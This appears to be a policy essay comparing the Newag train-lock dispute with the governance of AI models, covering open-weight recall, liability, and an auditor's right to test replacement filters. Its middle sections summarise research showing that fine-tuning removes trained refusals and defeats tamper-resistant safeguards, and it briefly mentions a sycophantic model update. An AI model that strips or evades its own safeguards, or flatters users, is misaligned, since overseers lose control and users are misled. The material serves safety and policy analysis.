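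Newag denies programming its trains to punish customers for using other workshops. Newag (2025) blames faults on interference by the hacker group Dragon Sector, which it says put passengers in danger. But Woźniak reports in *Newag admits* that the company has conceded that Dragon Sector did not modify the trains' software, and reading software does not make a train less safe. Newag's better argument is that the group's public talks could teach others how to attack trains, since other manufacturers use the same controllers.

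Krechetov and Savenkova (2024), in *Litigation over IT scandal involving Newag trains begins*, reported that Newag had sued SPS and Dragon Sector in Warsaw for defamation and copyright infringement. By March 2026 it was pursuing two suits, seeking more than 6.4 million złoty in Warsaw for copyright infringement and unfair competition, and more than 5.1 million in Gdańsk, mainly for damage to its reputation. The defendants, who had reported the locks, include individual researchers. Poland's competition authority has opened an inquiry into Newag's conduct, and law enforcement has also taken up the case, but who installed the locks remains an open question.

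### Which arguments carry over to AI

The strongest argument for locking open weights is that someone who removes a model's safeguards could use it to harm others. But open weights are also the hardest to lock. A phone rejects altered software because its maker built in a check, and ordinary computers have no such check for weights. If a chipmaker added one, the chip could not distinguish a dangerously altered model from one a student had just trained, so it would have to block every model without an approved signature. Researchers and small companies would then need permission to run their own models.

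Users of a hosted model can't alter its weights, so the risk of tampering comes from intruders and the developer's own staff, as when someone changed Grok's prompt without permission. A customer who has a copy of a closed model can often edit the filters around it, but the vendor knows who that customer is and can enforce a contract.

The claim that owners can't judge software also applies to AI developers, who can't read a model's intentions in its weights the way a phone maker can read its own source code. OpenAI released its sycophantic GPT-4o update even though it knew more about the update than any outsider did. Developers still know more than most users, because they have the training data and test results. Someone who can't judge an open model can rely on independent specialists who have studied the same weights.

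A new EU law, Directive 2024/2853, ties liability for a product to control over it. The directive treats software as a product and covers products sold after December 9, 2026. A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that a product was probably sound when sold, but not if the defect comes from an update under its control or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control takes on the manufacturer's liability for the change. These rules fit hosted models well, because the developer controls every update. They work less well for open weights, because an injured person may never find out who altered the copy that caused the harm. The directive also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity.

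The critics' complaint about inspection applies more strongly to hosted models than to phones or trains. SPS had the trains in its workshop, so Dragon Sector could access their software. A customer of a hosted model has no copy of the software to inspect. If the developer wrote a rule like the one the researchers described, making the service worse for customers who also used a rival, outsiders could only try to infer it from the model's answers.

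Lock-in also depends on how a model is deployed. When Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude in 2025, OpenAI could not have bought the same model from a company that wasn't bound by Anthropic's terms. Several companies host gpt-oss-120b, so customers who dislike one can move to another or run the model themselves.

| | Locked device | Hosted model | Customer-held model | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
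| Copying | Others can copy the software, but it may not run elsewhere | Only someone who steals the weights has a copy | The customer's staff may be able to copy the weights | Anyone can make a perfect copy |
| Recall | The maker can replace or block software on connected devices | The developer can withdraw the model from everyone | The vendor depends on the contract unless it has kept remote access | Nobody can recall every copy |
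| Inspection | Skilled researchers can sometimes extract the code | Outsiders see only answers, unless the developer gives them access | The customer can inspect whatever the vendor has not encrypted | Anyone can study the weights, though they are hard to interpret |
| Repair | The maker and approved workshops | The developer | The customer for outer filters, the vendor for weights | Anyone with the skill, for their own copy |
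| Removal of safeguards | Requires a flaw in the lock | Users may trick a safeguard but can't delete it | The customer can remove filters it controls | Anyone with some skill can retrain the model or leave out the filters |
| Stolen key or login | A thief can sign software for every device that trusts the key | A thief can change the service for all users until the developer notices | A thief can sign a bad update, but the customer may refuse it | A thief can pass off an altered model as genuine, but existing copies do not change |

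Stolen keys do the most damage where many machines rely on the same one. In 2024 the security company Binarly reported that hundreds of PC models used a Secure Boot key intended only for testing, and that its secret half had leaked. Anyone with it could bypass Secure Boot on those machines. No key controls copies of open weights, so they avoid this danger, but nobody can send them a compulsory fix either.

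### Checking and recalling open weights

A hospital that downloads open weights can hash the files and compare the result with the developer's published hash. If the two match, the hospital has exactly the weights that outside researchers studied, and their findings should apply to its copy if it uses the same settings. The researchers can also repeat each other's tests years later, which outsiders can't do with a hosted model once the developer has retired the snapshot.

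The hash identifies the model but does not show how it works. Dragon Sector could compare the coordinates in a train's software with the locations of workshops on a map, but a model's weights contain no such readable clue. Open weights therefore let many more people look for a hidden trigger, but there is no guarantee that any of them will find it.

If someone finds something dangerous in a model whose weights have been released, the developer can't take the model back. Suppose 100,000 people have downloaded it and 99.9% agree to delete their copies. That leaves 100 copies, and any one of their owners can upload the model again. Publishing a corrected version helps careful users, but anyone who wants the fault will keep the old one. Anthropic, by contrast, could withdraw Fable 5 from every customer at once, but the public could not inspect its weights before or after the suspension.

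### How long safeguards in open weights last

Someone running open weights can leave out any filter that is a separate program. Only safeguards trained into the weights come with every copy, and researchers have found most of them easy to remove. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) showed that a little further training could undo a model's refusals, and that even harmless training data sometimes weakened them. The same method worked on a hosted model through its developer's customisation service, but a developer can screen the training data on such a service or shut it down.

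Researchers have since tried to train safeguards that survive retraining. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) reported a method that withstood many of the attacks its developers tried. Later that year, *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* found that small changes to the attack setup could defeat this method and one other. An attacker needs only one attempt to work and can practise privately on a copy, so a safeguard that withstands a fixed list of attacks may not last long after release.

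A more promising approach is to leave dangerous knowledge out of the model. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed documents about dangerous biology from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on such material, far more than earlier safeguards had, with no noticeable loss of unrelated abilities. But they could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt. Leaving out data is also less suited to preventing hacking, because much of what an attacker needs to know is everyday programming knowledge.

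A developer considering releasing weights should therefore assume that someone will remove the safeguards. OpenAI did this before it released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. It trained versions of the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and concluded that even these did not reach the "High" level defined in its own rules. The value of such a test depends on the developer trying at least as hard as future attackers, who will have better methods and cheaper computing.

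### An override for auditors

Schoen designed owner override for people whose own computers might be used against them. A hosted model runs on servers owned by the developer or a cloud company, so the override would go to the party outsiders want to check. In the earlier medical assistant example, the server's owner could keep reporting the approved measurement after the system prompt had changed, so the hospital would have no reason to trust the report. Schoen anticipated this problem when listing the override's drawbacks, since a hospital using someone else's server is in much the same position as a computing project that relies on strangers' machines.

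For AI, an override would have to belong to an auditor and let her change a system without misreporting what was running. The auditor could have a right to inspect a safeguard and replace it on a separate copy of the service:

1. The developer sets up a copy with the same weights, prompts, filters and monitors as the public service, but with no customers and no internet connection.
2. The auditor reads the filter's rules and installs a different filter on the copy.
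3. The copy's attestation reports the replacement, so nobody can mistake its results for those of the public service.
4. The auditor sends the same questions to both versions of the filter and compares the results.
5. The public service keeps its original filter until the developer changes it or a regulator orders a change.

Suppose the auditor sends 1,000 ordinary biology questions and 200 dangerous ones to both filters. The original filter blocks 150 of the ordinary questions and 190 of the dangerous ones. Her replacement blocks 60 and 192. The difference of two dangerous questions could be chance, but the replacement clearly lets through more ordinary questions. She can now support her criticism with a working alternative, which she couldn't do if she could only read the developer's test results.

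This right would be narrower than the power to edit safeguards on the live system. A mistake by the auditor would not affect customers, and an intruder who stole her login could not weaken the public filter. The intruder might still get access to a copy of the model with a weaker filter, so the developer would need to guard that copy as carefully as its own unreleased models.

Customers could also use the auditor's filter. A hospital that trusts it more than the developer's could add it for its own account and leave the developer's in place. An answer would then have to pass both filters, so anything the developer blocks would stay blocked. Replacing the developer's filter is riskier, because the new one might allow something the old one would have stopped. A developer could reasonably let everyone add a filter but allow replacement only in test copies.

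GPLv3 suggests a simpler rule for customer-held systems. A vendor that can replace a filter after delivery should give the customer the means to replace it too. If neither can replace it, the vendor has no such duty. Under this rule, a bank could appoint its own auditor to try a different filter on one server without waiting for the vendor. Where the filter protects people outside the bank, the law could still require tests before the bank used the new one for real customers. Open weights need no override, since each operator can already replace anything in its own copy.

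A right to inspect also has to protect the person who uses it. Newag sued the researchers who examined its trains, even though the workshop servicing the trains had invited them in. In the United States, researchers asked for an exemption from the ban on breaking digital locks so they could test generative AI for bias and other harmful behaviour. The Copyright Office recommended against it in 2024, largely because the main obstacle for researchers was that companies control the accounts on their own services, which a copyright exemption would not change. An auditor of a hosted model would therefore need a right to keep her account as well as protection from being sued.
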